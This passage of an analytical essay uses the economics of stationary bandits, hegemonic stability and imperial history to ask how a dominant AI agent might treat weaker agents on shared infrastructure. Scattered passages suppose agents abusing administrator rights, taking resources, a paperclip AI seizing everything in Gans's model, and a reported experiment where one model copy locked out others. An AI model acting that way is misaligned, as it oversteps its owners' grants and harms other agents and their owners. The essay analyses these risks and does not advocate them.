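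Olson objected to calling such a ruler predatory and compared him to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf, who eats them. By the definitions used here, whether the ruler is a predator depends on how his subjects would fare without him. A ruler who leaves them 25 is extracting if they would otherwise face roving bandits and keep almost nothing, but he is a predator if they could have kept order by themselves and enjoyed the whole 100. Olson believed that small groups, such as bands of hunter-gatherers, usually keep the peace by agreement, and that only large populations need a bandit to do it for them. This weakens his defence of the stationary bandit when the subjects are a dozen agents sharing a computing cluster, since a dozen may be few enough to manage without him.

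### A ruler who owns part of the economy

The bandit taxes heavily because lower output hurts him only through his tax receipts. If he also owns a share $s$ of the economy, he gets that share of whatever remains after tax, so his total income is

$$100(1-t)\,[\,t + s(1-t)\,]$$

and the best tax rate for him, as long as $s$ is no more than a half, is

$$t^* = \frac{1-2s}{2(1-s)}$$

A ruler who owns none of the economy taxes it at 50%, one who owns a quarter taxes at one third, and one who owns half doesn't tax at all. Suppose a ruler who owns a quarter has been charging 50%. He gets 31.25 and everyone else together gets 18.75. If he cuts the rate to one third, he gets 33.3 and the others together get 33.3, so he gains about 2 and they gain nearly 15. A ruler who owns half would also pay for the good that raises output from 100 to 130, because it costs him 10 and brings him 15.

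Olson used this reasoning to explain why a democratic majority that earns much of the national income should redistribute less to itself than a dictator would. It also implies that an actor with a small stake and some power to take can be very destructive. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to stop only when society loses at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. An AI agent with administrator rights and little use for anyone else's work would be in a similar position. An agent that runs its own business on the others' code has something to lose by discouraging them from writing it.

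### How plunder returns

A stationary bandit has reason to keep to his tax rate only if he expects to stay in power long enough. Suppose his subjects have produced 50, expecting to pay half. He can take 25 now and 25 in every later year that he stays in power, or take all 50 now, after which nobody will work for him again. If his chance of lasting another year is always $\delta$, keeping to the tax is worth $25/(1-\delta)$ to him, which is more than 50 only if $\delta$ is above 0.5. Savings raise that threshold, to 0.9 if the subjects have also put aside 200 that he could seize.

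Olson concluded that a ruler with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again. He thought this partly explained why people have wished their kings long lives and accepted hereditary succession, even though a king's son is unlikely to be the best person for the job. No court can hold even a patient ruler to his promises, so his subjects invest less than they would if they trusted him. Ma and Rubin (2017) suggest in *The Paradox of Power* that absolute rulers may keep their administrations weak to make such promises believable, which could help explain the low taxes of Qing China.

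Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, adds military technology to the conditions that keep a bandit stationary, and expects the arrangement to break down after sudden price shocks. If the price of grain triples this year, for example, the stored grain may be worth more than many years of ordinary taxes. Software agents may have short horizons even without such a shock. An agent whose owner plans to replace it next month is in much the same position as a dictator expecting a coup, unless the owner has a reputation to protect.

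A ruler may have to tax lightly if his subjects can leave, but if they are going to leave anyway, he has no future revenue from them to protect. A bandit may as well take everything from a traveller who is only crossing his territory, and the strongest agent in an online market may as well do the same to an agent that enters for a single purchase.

The ruler's best tax rate also depends on how strongly output responds to it. If output is $100(1-t)^{\varepsilon}$, the best rate is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. The earlier example had $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, where taxes discourage work much less, the rate rises to 80% and subjects keep about 13 out of an output of 67. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the ruler can take everything every year without reducing output. The assumption that taxes discourage work may be the one most likely to fail among AI agents. A person who keeps a fifth of the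 harvest will probably work less, but an agent told to finish a job may work just as hard whoever gets the proceeds. Its owner could still withdraw it, but only after noticing the loss.

The ruler also has to want revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson had acknowledged that the main harm from autocrats comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, which at least gives them a use for revenue. But a ruler who cares more about remaking society than about revenue has less reason to spare the people who produce it.

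### When a settled ruler is worse than bandits

Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001) challenged Olson's argument more directly. In their model, a state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends can leave both output and popular welfare lower than organised banditry or even anarchy would.

This can happen because a settled ruler may be much better at taking what people produce. Suppose roving bandits find only a quarter of it. To the victims this is like a 25% tax, so they produce 75 and keep about 56. A ruler with a tax collector in every village can take whatever share he likes. He chooses half, output falls to 50 and his subjects keep 25. Olson's conclusion holds only if anarchy is very bad, and numerous but clumsy bandits may not make it bad enough.

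Moselle and Polak also argue that a ruler's ability to provide public goods can make his subjects poorer after he adjusts their taxes, because he chooses goods that raise his revenue, not necessarily their welfare. For example, suppose that irrigation raises output without tax from 100 to 110 but also ties farmers to their fields, so that output responds less to taxes and $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.25. The ruler then raises the tax from 50% to 80%. Output rises from 50 to about 74, but the farmers keep less than 15, down from 25. If the irrigation costs 10, the group as a whole still gains even though the farmers lose. A shared platform that makes every agent more productive but also makes it harder to work elsewhere could have the same effect.

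An earlier version, Moselle and Polak (1997), extended the model to a long-lived king whose subjects form expectations about his taxes, and reached similarly pessimistic conclusions. Competition between the state and organised crime also typically reduced popular welfare. These results show that a settled ruler can be worse than bandits, but not how often this happens. They undermine the inference that a strong agent must be good for the others because it maintains things they use.

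### The hegemon as tax collector

Gilpin's account of world politics, which Snidal classed as the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory, resembles Olson's account of government. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (Lanoszka, 2011) describes Gilpin's hegemon as taxing weaker states much as a government taxes its citizens, even for goods it could provide alone, with the benefits tilted in its favour.

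The two Atlantises show what such a tax might do. When Big can't make Little pay, Big buys 16 units of defence and each country nets 16. Suppose Big can force a contribution and buys the ideal amount, 36 units, which is worth 48 to Big and 24 to Little. If Little has to pay 12, it nets 12 and Big nets 24. Little would rather free ride, but it still nets far more than the 4 it would get without Big. Big could make Little pay up to 20 without leaving it worse off than it would be alone. Coercion can therefore increase the joint surplus and still benefit Little compared with being alone, but the same power lets Big take more than 20.

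Lanoszka doubts that this arrangement counts as coercive when the weaker states gain on balance, since they may comply out of self-interest. Gilpin expected some restraint because he thought public goods make a hegemon's power acceptable to others. A hegemon that took more than the goods were worth would undermine that acceptance, although it might not need acceptance if its force were great enough.

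In *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon*, the economist Hamada (1995) argued that whether the strong exploit the weak depends on the kind of good involved. He compared the world to a manor where small farmers free ride on the roads and irrigation that a great lord provides. But when the lord trades with them in private goods, he can use his market power to get better prices.

In his model of public goods, two countries with equal incomes per person decide how much to contribute. If the smaller country has less than two fifths of the total population, it contributes nothing and the larger one gives a third of its income, which would be the ideal rate if both countries paid it. If the larger country's share of the population falls from 90% to 60%, the amount of the good per person falls by a third.

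In Hamada's model of trade, the large country can instead exploit the small one, because it can gain from the kind of tariff that Conybeare described. The small country can't influence the terms of trade, so its best response is to have no tariff. A large country gains little from exploiting a very small partner, as Hamada illustrates with China taxing imports from Monaco, and partners of similar size can retaliate. The most attractive target is therefore a country large enough to be worth exploiting but too small to retaliate.

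A tariff alone can't leave the small country worse off than it would be without trade, so this is extraction rather than predation. Hamada's distinction also greatly reduces the disagreement between Conybeare and the defenders of hegemonic stability, because the same state can provide one good and exploit its partners over another. He thought the United States had always been selfish, and that after 1945 its interests had roughly coincided with everyone else's. A dominant AI agent could likewise maintain the shared scanner for free and overcharge for computing time.

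### Taking everything

The bandit, the lord and the large trading country all leave the weak with something because they profit from doing so. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a world without that incentive. The goods already exist, and a fixed ranking by strength, which everyone knows, determines who gets them. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything itself, and agents can't form coalitions.

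An equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent wants anything that a weaker agent holds. One equilibrium arises when the strongest agent takes its favourite bundle, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on down the ranking. If there are 10 hours of computing time and each of four agents can use at most 4 hours, they get 4, 4, 2 and 0 hours, from strongest to weakest. This outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, because giving the fourth agent an hour would mean taking it from another agent that wants it.

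Only the limit on what each agent can use protects the second and third agents. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that without such limits the strongest would get everything, and they defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They also warn that the outcome may not be efficient once goods have to be produced, since a strong agent may choose a production method that needlessly leaves less for the others. Rubinstein called the article a rhetorical exercise, intended partly to show how much the usual praise of markets depends on the initial distribution of wealth.

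Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds an AI to the jungle model. The AI is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of one that wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole world into paperclip factories. People in the model have different strengths and own various resources, while the AI starts with none. If the AI is stronger than every person, and more resources would always let it make more paperclips, then in the only equilibrium it takes everything. This result also depends on the jungle model's other assumptions, that using force takes no resources, that people can't join together and that resources aren't reduced when they are taken.

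Gans then assumed that the AI must spend resources to gain strength. At any given strength, it can rob everyone weaker. It robs the weakest first and uses what it takes to fund its next increase in strength. If each increase brings in more than it costs, the AI ends up robbing everyone. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, spread evenly over people whose strengths run evenly from 0 to 1. If reaching strength $y$ costs $25y^2$ units, the AI seizes all 100 and nets 75. If it costs $100y^2$, the AI stops at $y = 0.5$, having spent 25 units to take 50 from the weaker half. The stronger half keep their resources because robbing them would cost more than it brought in.

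Gans also gave a reason why the paperclip AI might never try to seize resources. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by building specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would want power for its own purposes and would be stronger than the AI that built it, so it could take that AI's resources too. The paperclip AI would then face the same control problem that people face with AI. A sufficiently intelligent one would foresee this and build only research assistants, which can't seize anything. It would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concluded that people couldn't be worse off for its existence.

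The argument depends heavily on its first assumption. Gans acknowledged that an AI wouldn't need to trust a successor if it could improve itself and keep its goals, and that it would have little to fear from its offspring if it could give them the right goals. He doubted that an AI would find it any easier than people do to give its offspring the right goals, and left open whether it could improve itself and keep its own. Anthropic's experiment, in which one copy of a model often locked out the others, gives his worry some support. However, his argument explains only why an AI might not acquire force. It doesn't cover an agent whose owner has already given it administrator rights over a shared machine, because that agent can use them without building anything dangerous.

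### Leaving the others alone

Olson's ruler leaves his subjects in place because he gains more by taxing their work than by robbing them. Suppose a farmer's land yields 50 and the ruler takes half, or 25. If the ruler could get 40 by working the land without the farmer, he would gain more by seizing it. Likewise, a dominant agent that is far more productive than the others may gain more by seizing their scarce resources, such as computing time, than by taxing what they produce. If the others hold nothing it wants, it may have no reason to deal with them at all. Olson noted that hunting and gathering tribes had little incentive to conquer each other, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own subsistence to support the guards.

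Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, modelled a peaceful version of this outcome. Each agent in their economy spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on those of others. The total amount of money never changes, and each agent cares about its average benefit in the very long run. Suppose agent A spends a share $p$ of its money on B's products, and B spends a share $q$ on A's. A dollar brings A a benefit of $a$ if it spends the dollar on itself and $b$ if it buys from B. A's long-run benefit is then

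$$V_A = \frac{q}{p+q}\,[\,pb + (1-p)a\,]$$

where the fraction is the share of all the money that A ends up holding. Buying from B gets A better products but sends money away. A gains from buying more only if $q(b-a)$ exceeds $a$, and since $q$ can't be more than 1, B's products must be at least twice as good per dollar as A's own. The same holds for B, and unless both conditions are met, there is no trade in equilibrium.

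This is a social dilemma. Suppose each agent starts with half a dollar, and gets 1 per dollar it spends on itself and 1.8 per dollar it spends buying from the other. If neither buys from the other, each gets 0.5. If both buy only from each other, each gets 0.9. But if A stops buying while B keeps buying, A eventually holds the whole dollar and gets 1. So the trade collapses, although both would be better off trading.

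Cai and colleagues then considered two highly capable AI agents and two less capable humans, where any buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs have no reason to buy from the humans, since they do better by spending on themselves or each other. A human who buys from an AI therefore never gets the money back and eventually runs out. In every equilibrium, the AIs trade only among themselves and so do the humans, who gain nothing from the AIs and end up exactly at the baseline. This would no longer be true if the AIs also competed with the humans for land and energy, which the model leaves out.

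Several of the model's assumptions make separation more likely. Its buyers care about an infinite future, whereas a buyer that cared only about the next year might spend its savings on a much better product. Capable agents can help the others only by selling to them, so the others can't benefit from a scanner that a strong agent built for itself and left open to them. More importantly, a capable agent in the model can serve itself without running short of time or computing power. In Hamada's trade model, labour is limited, so even a country that is better at making everything can gain by buying from a weaker one.

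Suppose a strong agent can write 10 functions or 10 tests an hour, and a weak one can write 1 function or 5 tests. If the weak agent spends an hour writing 5 tests for the strong one, it gives up 1 function and saves the strong agent half an hour, which is enough time to write 5 functions. Both are better off if the strong agent gives the weak one between 1 and 5 functions in return. But the strong agent has to check the tests, and if that takes more than half an hour, it would be quicker to write them itself.

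## What dominant states have done with their power

In theory, a dominant actor may pay for a good that everyone uses, charge for it, plunder the others or ignore them. Dominant states have done all four, often treating different neighbours differently at the same time. To compare these states, it helps to ask what good each one provided, who paid for it, what the state took, and whether the weaker parties ended up below the baseline. The last question is usually the hardest, because we can't observe how, for example, the other Greek cities would have fared in the fifth century BC without Athens.

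### Athens and its allies

In 478 BC, after a Greek coalition had driven back a Persian invasion, Athens and many smaller cities around the Aegean formed an alliance to continue the war. It is called the Delian League after the island of Delos, where its members kept their common treasury. The public good it provided was protection from Persia. Athens decided which members would send ships and which would pay money, and the historian Thucydides puts the first year's payments at 460 talents. A warship had a crew of about 200. At a drachma a day for each man, a crew cost a talent a month, so 460 talents could have kept 57 ships at sea for an eight-month season. The allies therefore paid for a large part of their own protection.

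Over time, most of Athens's allies in the Delian League chose to send money instead of ships because their citizens disliked long campaigns. Their money built up the Athenian navy, and when they later wanted to leave the league, they had neither the ships nor the practice to fight Athens. Thucydides blamed the allies themselves for this.

In 454 BC Athens moved the treasury of the Delian League, its alliance against Persia, to its own city and began giving a sixtieth of the members' tribute to its patron goddess. According to the biographer Plutarch, the Athenian leader Pericles argued that the city owed its allies no account of their money as long as it kept the Persians away. In 425 BC, during a long war with Sparta, Athens raised the total it demanded to more than 1,400 talents. It also besieged members that tried to leave.

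For most members of the Delian League, Athenian rule looks like extraction. Many cities on the coast of Asia Minor had paid tribute to Persia before the league existed, and Persia got them back in 386 BC, eighteen years after Athens lost its war with Sparta. Their alternative to Athenian rule was therefore poor. When Athens founded a second league in the 370s BC, dozens of cities joined, but only after it had promised not to collect tribute or install garrisons.

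Melos was a small island that had stayed out of Athens' league. In 416 BC Athens ordered it to submit and, when it refused, besieged it, killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take the land. This was predation. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys explain that tolerating a weak neutral would make Athens look weak to its own subjects, so the attack was partly a way to protect the income Athens drew from them. League membership did not protect a city that disobeyed, as Athens had shown five years earlier when it treated Scione, an ally that had revolted, in the same way.

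In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) counts Athens as a predatory hegemon and notes that Pericles himself called its empire a tyranny. By the definitions used here, the label fits Athens's treatment of Melos and Scione much better than its treatment of the cities it protected from Persian rule.

### Britain from 1846 to 1914

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, without requiring anything from other countries in return. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, credits Britain with several goods besides an open market: London banks financed world trade, other countries trusted the pound enough to hold it as a reserve, and the Bank of England could act as a lender of last resort. British farmers eventually bore much of the cost of the open market, because Britain let its agriculture decline when cheap American grain arrived.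 The United States sold into this market while keeping its own tariffs high, and Britain didn't have the means to stop it.

Britain was also less of a free trader than its reputation suggests. The economic historian Nye finds in *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899* that British tariffs stayed higher than French ones until the last few decades of the nineteenth century.

Weaker countries had less choice about trading. Krasner describes how Britain frequently intervened in Latin America, colonial expansion opened the interior of Africa, and India was forced into the world economy. After its defeat in the Opium War of 1839–42, China had to open five ports, give up Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars. In 1896 the colonial government of India taxed cloth from Indian mills at 3.5%, to cancel the small advantage they gained over British mills from an import duty at the same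 rate. The United States could protect its industries with far higher tariffs because Britain could not dictate its trade policy.

China was almost certainly worse off than it would have been without Britain. India is harder to judge, because another European power might have conquered it instead. Krasner's measures of openness don't distinguish trade a country chose from trade forced on it by gunboats, so the score for the whole system can rise while some countries in it are losing.

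It isn't clear how much Britain gained from its empire. *Imperial Measurement*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues that imperialism made some people very rich but may not have benefited the country as a whole. If that is right, colonial conquest may have reduced the joint surplus as well as redistributing it.

### The campaign against the slave trade

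Britain also spent sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, which brought it no noticeable gain in wealth or power. Before Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807, British ships carried about half of the people transported. Afterwards the Royal Navy kept squadrons off West Africa and the Americas to catch slave ships, and Britain bribed or pressured other governments to give up the trade. It fought a short war with Brazil over this in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. They estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the effort and that it cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Rich countries spent an average of 0.23% of national income on untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

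The naval, diplomatic and legal costs of policing everyone else account for only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.78%. The largest items are 0.55 for the slave trade itself, including supplies to slave traders, and 0.54 for lower exports to the British West Indies. (The eight items add up to 1.95. The difference of 0.17 equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the slave trade item.) Most of the cost was therefore income that Britain lost when it gave up slave trading and slavery while its competitors carried on. A dominant actor that has been profiting from predation may lose far more by stopping than it spends on any public good it goes on to provide.

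Self-interest explains very little of Britain's campaign against slavery. Kaufmann and Pape attribute it mainly to religious groups that wanted to reform British society, and to moments when one of the main political factions needed their support. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan's study of the votes on ending the patrols also found ideology to be the main reason for supporting the patrols. So a dominant state can pay for something that mainly benefits powerless foreigners. But Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it was the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history, and they think such efforts are very rare.

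### No leader, 1929 to 1933

Kindleberger studied the years between the world wars, when the world economy had no stabilizer, and concluded that it needs one. He thought a leader should keep its market open to goods that others are desperate to sell, keep lending abroad in a slump, and provide emergency credit in a panic. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, summarize the usual account of the period, in which Britain was no longer able to lead and the United States was unwilling.

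The United States raised its tariffs with the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, and other countries followed. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, foreign central banks lent too little and too late to stop the panic from spreading. Britain left the gold standard in September and gave its empire extensive trade preferences in 1932. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the United States off gold, which undercut an international conference on rebuilding the monetary system. By Kindleberger's count, monthly world imports fell from about $3.0 billion in January 1929 to $1.0 billion in January 1933, partly because prices fell.

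The interwar world more or less had a dominant state, the United States. In 1928 its economy was 3.2 times the size of the next largest, but its share of world trade was only 26% above the next largest, whereas Britain's had been about double its nearest rival's in the late nineteenth century. Krasner leaves open whether the United States was strong enough to create an open system by itself, but he makes clear that it barely tried. The period is therefore better evidence about a strong state that refuses to lead than about what weaker states would do without a strong one.

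Weaker parties can also end up worse off without anyone taking anything from them. In the 1920s Germany borrowed from the United States to pay reparations to Britain and France, which used the money to repay their war debts to the United States. When American lending contracted in the late 1920s, none of these countries could easily adjust. Some borrowers may have ended up worse off than if they had never received the loans, because they had organised their finances around them. Similarly, an agent that relies on another agent's free scanner may be in more trouble when the scanner disappears than an agent that always did its own checks.

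### The United States from 1945 to 1971

After the Second World War the United States did much of what Kindleberger thought it should have done earlier. Through the Marshall Plan, it gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, equal to nearly 5% of American output in 1948. Most of this was grants. Under the monetary system that 44 countries had designed at Bretton Woods in 1944, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised their governments an ounce of gold for every $35. It also led several rounds of tariff cuts and protected its allies militarily. Krasner adds that the United States accepted the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions, although both departed from free trade, because it wanted to keep Western Europe and Japan on its side.

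The United States benefited too. It used its economic leverage to make Britain give up its imperial trade preferences. Because foreigners wanted dollars, it could pay for its deficits in its own currency. Russett (1985), in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, argues that many of the goods the United States provided were private rather than public and particularly benefited the country itself. He thinks this helps explain why it kept so much influence after its share of the world economy had fallen.

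By 1971 foreign governments held far more dollars than the United States could redeem in gold. That August President Nixon stopped redeeming them without consulting those governments and imposed a temporary 10% surcharge on imports. In December the United States raised the official price of gold to $38 an ounce. The countries that had cooperated most lost the most, because reserves kept in dollars on the promise of redemption lost about 8% of their value in gold, while central banks that had demanded gold earlier avoided the loss.

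This loss was small compared with what the allies had gained. Western Europe and Japan had grown very quickly, and it is hard to imagine a baseline that would leave them worse off. But the United States also helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Neither country was threatening to attack it, and neither received a public good that could plausibly make up for the loss.

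Like Stone and colleagues, Walt attributes American generosity towards allies to the need for strong partners against the Soviet Union. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union also needed strong allies, yet it dismantled factories in its part of Germany and shipped them home. It was much poorer than the United States and had just suffered enormous destruction. Having a rival may lead a dominant state to value its allies' prosperity, but the state must also be able to wait for the benefits.

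### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Walt argues that the United States became careless after the Cold War and predatory in Donald Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. He defines predation by what the hegemon wants, and his definition is broader than the one used here because it also covers extraction. A predatory hegemon wants to gain more than its partner from every deal. It would rather have a deal that makes the partner worse off than one from which both gain but the partner gains more, even if the second deal is better for both.

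Much of Walt's evidence concerns tariffs and military protection. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal in the hope that Trump would keep supporting Ukraine. Japan and South Korea got lower tariffs after they promised to invest in the United States. Trump raised tariffs on India to 50%, and put a 40% tariff on Brazil to make it pardon its former president, but Brazil refused. He also threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plan to annex Greenland. Walt contrasts this with earlier presidents, who sometimes treated allies roughly but rarely tried to exploit them.

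White House spokesperson Anna Kelly defended the same deals in August 2025, saying they were levelling the playing field for American farmers and workers and bringing in trillions of dollars of investment. The analyst Oren Cass had earlier made a more interesting argument for the policy, describing it as a demand for reciprocity. If allies have been free riding on American protection for decades, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances would predict, then asking them to pay is no more predatory than charging for the scanner. Walt answers that the administration is using protection to get economic concessions, not to strengthen the alliances, and that its tariffs make it harder for allies to afford their own defence.

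In a reply to Walt, Alfredo Toro Hardy accepts the description of Trump's policy but doubts that it should be called hegemony. If a hegemon is a state that others follow partly because they want to, then a state that relies on threats may be losing its hegemony even as its tariff revenue rises.

Whether the allies have fallen below the baseline depends on the comparison. Most were probably better off than if the United States had never offered them protection or a market, but worse off than in 2024. They may look worst off compared with a world in which they had never come to depend on the United States. Krasner explains why openness gives a large, developed state leverage. A small country trades a larger share of what it produces, so it loses more if trade stops, and it may find it harder to move its workers and capital into other industries. The longer it has relied on the large market,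 the more it would give up to keep access. An open market can therefore benefit small states at first and later give the large state leverage over them, much as the payments Athens's allies made for protection strengthened the Athenian navy.

Walt predicts that the strategy will fail. Threats to withdraw protection lose their force if the United States never acts on them, but acting on them leaves it with nothing more to threaten. Weaker states can also find other partners. By January 2026 Canada had set a goal of doubling its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and the European Union had signed new trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and a group of South American countries. China, which controls the market for refined rare-earth elements, got Trump to suspend his trade war with it. These examples support Gowa's argument that exploited partners go elsewhere,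 but announcing a trade deal is much easier than replacing the American market. Walt's evidence also covers only one year, too little to tell whether the United States will lose more from the policy than it gains.

### Does concentrated power go with open trade?

A few stories can't establish a general rule, so political scientists have measured power and trade openness over long periods. Krasner made the first influential attempt, measuring openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much trade stayed within regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading states' income per person, total output, and shares of world trade and investment.

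| Period | Trade | Largest share of world trade, as a multiple of the next largest | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain, 2.01 in 1860 | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closing modestly | Britain, 2.22 in 1880 and 2.17 in 1890 | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opening | Britain, 1.20 in 1913 | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States, 1.26 in 1928 | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States, 2.15 in 1958 | Yes |
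| 1960 to early 1970s | Still mostly open | United States, 1.18 in 1973 | Not fully |

Krasner judged that the theory explained three of the six periods, but coin tosses would get at least three right about two times in three. The verdict on 1880–1900 is also generous. By share of trade, Britain was further ahead of its nearest rival in 1890 than in 1860, yet trade was becoming less open. The period fits the theory only because Krasner expected openness when a hegemon is rising, and Britain's lead had begun to shrink. *Growth waves, systemic openness, and protectionism* (1992) also questions the verdict on the first period, because the major tariff cuts did not begin until about the middle of the century.

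Krasner explained the failures by domestic politics. He thought groups that had grown strong under earlier policies kept Britain committed to free trade after its decline and prevented the United States from leading after the First World War. This is plausible, but it means that a state's power doesn't determine how the state uses it. Keohane (1997), in *Problematic Lucidity*, concluded that Krasner had failed to answer his own question but had stated it so clearly that others could make progress on it.

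Some of this later work was unfavourable to the theory. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, found that Britain, usually one of the theory's two best cases, generally did not behave as the theory implied. Webb and Krasner then tested the prediction that the world economy would become less open as American power declined. The American share of the main industrial countries' output fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970 and stayed near that level until 1986. World trade nevertheless kept growing faster than world output, and American trade rose from 11% of national output in 1970 to 22% in 1987. Non-tariff barriers may have increased, but the data were too poor to tell.

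Webb and Krasner observed that these results contradict the theory only if the United States had stopped being a hegemon. The theory's defenders could also argue that openness takes decades to respond to a change in power, though nobody had worked out how long the delay should be. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory very hard to refute, because its defenders can choose both when hegemony ended and when the effects should appear.

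*The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* (Mansfield, 1992) reported a U-shaped relationship between the concentration of power among the major states and the level of world trade. Trade was highest when power was either highly concentrated or widely spread, and lowest in between. Keohane noted that this fits Krasner's theory, which predicted openness both under a hegemon and among many small, developed states. If the pattern is real, trade suffers most when a few large states are each strong enough to act independently. A population of AI agents might likewise do best with no dominant agent, and better with one than with three.

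*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) has the largest recent dataset, covering about 77,000 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. It measures how similar two countries' policies are by the number of treaties both have signed. Powerful states signed a disproportionate number of treaties. Countries that signed more treaties with each other also traded more, even after controlling for tariffs and trade agreements, and increases in treaties tended to come before increases in trade. Two countries that each signed more treaties with the same hegemon traded more with each other than the treaties between them would predict.

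These results support the idea that hegemons help connect other countries, but don't establish cause and effect. Governments that expect to trade more may sign treaties in preparation. Powerful states also have more dealings of every kind, so they would probably sign more treaties even if they weren't creating an international order.

Broner and colleagues built a model to explain the pattern, and it is more useful for understanding who gains. In the model, each country has a favourite set of policies, such as product standards or a form of government, and trades more easily with countries whose policies resemble its own. Other countries move towards a large hegemon's policies because they want to trade with it, and each move gives the rest another reason to follow. Average welfare rises, but countries whose preferences are furthest from the hegemon's can lose.

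A simplified example shows how countries can lose without being forced. Suppose that every country gets 3 when each keeps its favourite policies. If all adopt the hegemon's policies, each gets 10 from trade but loses $16d$ from living under policies it dislikes, where $d$ is the distance from its favourite policies to the hegemon's and ranges evenly from 0 to 0.5. The average country's payoff doubles to 6, while the most distant country's falls to 2. The most distant country would still join, because once all the others have joined, refusing would leave it with nobody to trade with and a payoff of 0. In this example, one country in eight ends up worse off than before, even though all of them agreed to join and the hegemon charged them nothing.

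In the full model, the hegemon can also threaten to cut off trade with countries that don't align with it. A very large hegemon doesn't need the threat, and a small one can't attract enough followers to make it worthwhile. A hegemon of intermediate size may use it, and can increase trade integration so much that global welfare falls.

Even a dataset of 77,000 treaties contains only a few hegemons. Krasner studied two, Britain and the United States, each of which rose to dominance once, and more refined statistics can't do much about so small a sample. Two hundred annual observations provide far fewer than two hundred independent tests, because a country that is dominant one year will almost certainly be dominant the next. Britain's rise coincided with railways and steamships, while America's followed a world war and coincided with the Cold War, and any of these could have caused some of the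 changes in trade. Neither state became dominant by chance, so whatever made it strong may also have made it favour trade.

### What changed the behaviour of dominant states

The size of a state's lead is a poor guide to what it will do. By Krasner's figures, the American economy was 3.2 times the size of the next largest in both 1928 and 1950. The United States raised tariffs and let the monetary system collapse in the first period, but gave away billions and rebuilt that system in the second. Its lead in foreign investment had grown much larger by then, which may explain part of the change, but it had also lived through the depression and acquired a powerful rival. Britain was still the leading sea power when it went from being the largest slave trader to fighting the slave trade.

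Who the weaker parties were mattered at least as much. Dominant states have tended to treat useful allies well and to leave alone states strong enough to cause trouble, as Britain did with the United States. The worst treatment went to weak parties that had no powerful friend willing to intervene and that either had something worth taking or could be made an example of. Melos and China in 1839 both fit that description. According to Walt, American policy in 2025 was unusual in treating allies much like everyone else.

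Dominant states have treated some groups much better than others, so an average or a partial sample can mislead. Athens would look like a fairly useful protector in a study limited to cities threatened by Persia, and Britain would look like a generous trading partner in one limited to Western Europe. An AI agent could similarly earn an excellent reputation among the agents it depends on while taking whatever it can from newcomers.

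### Where the analogy with AI agents breaks down

Hegemonic stability theory assumes no authority above the states. AI agents usually run on machines that somebody controls, so the operator of a marketplace can remove a predatory agent without fighting a war. That makes domination by force much less secure than it was for Athens. The comparison with states is closer if the dominant agent itself holds the administrator rights, or if so many others depend on it that switching it off would do as much damage as the end of American lending did.

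AI agents also act for owners. A strong agent's gains usually go to the person or company that runs it, and the losses fall on the weaker agents' owners, so the baseline that matters is normally that of the weaker agents' owners. If one company owns all the agents, a transfer from weak to strong only moves money within the company, and nobody is poorer unless the transfer itself wastes something. Citizens and ruling groups are roughly equivalent to a state's owners, but a state's behavior may be harder to change. A British government that wanted to end the slave trade had to win votes in Parliament, while the owner of an AI agent may only have to change its instructions.

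An owner can also retrain or replace an agent, so its past conduct is weaker evidence of its future conduct than a state's would be. Twenty years of dealing with the United States taught its allies something about it, though not enough to foresee that it would stop converting their dollars into gold in August 1971. An agent that has maintained a shared library honestly for a year may run on a different model tomorrow under the same name. But an owner could correct an exploitative agent in a day.

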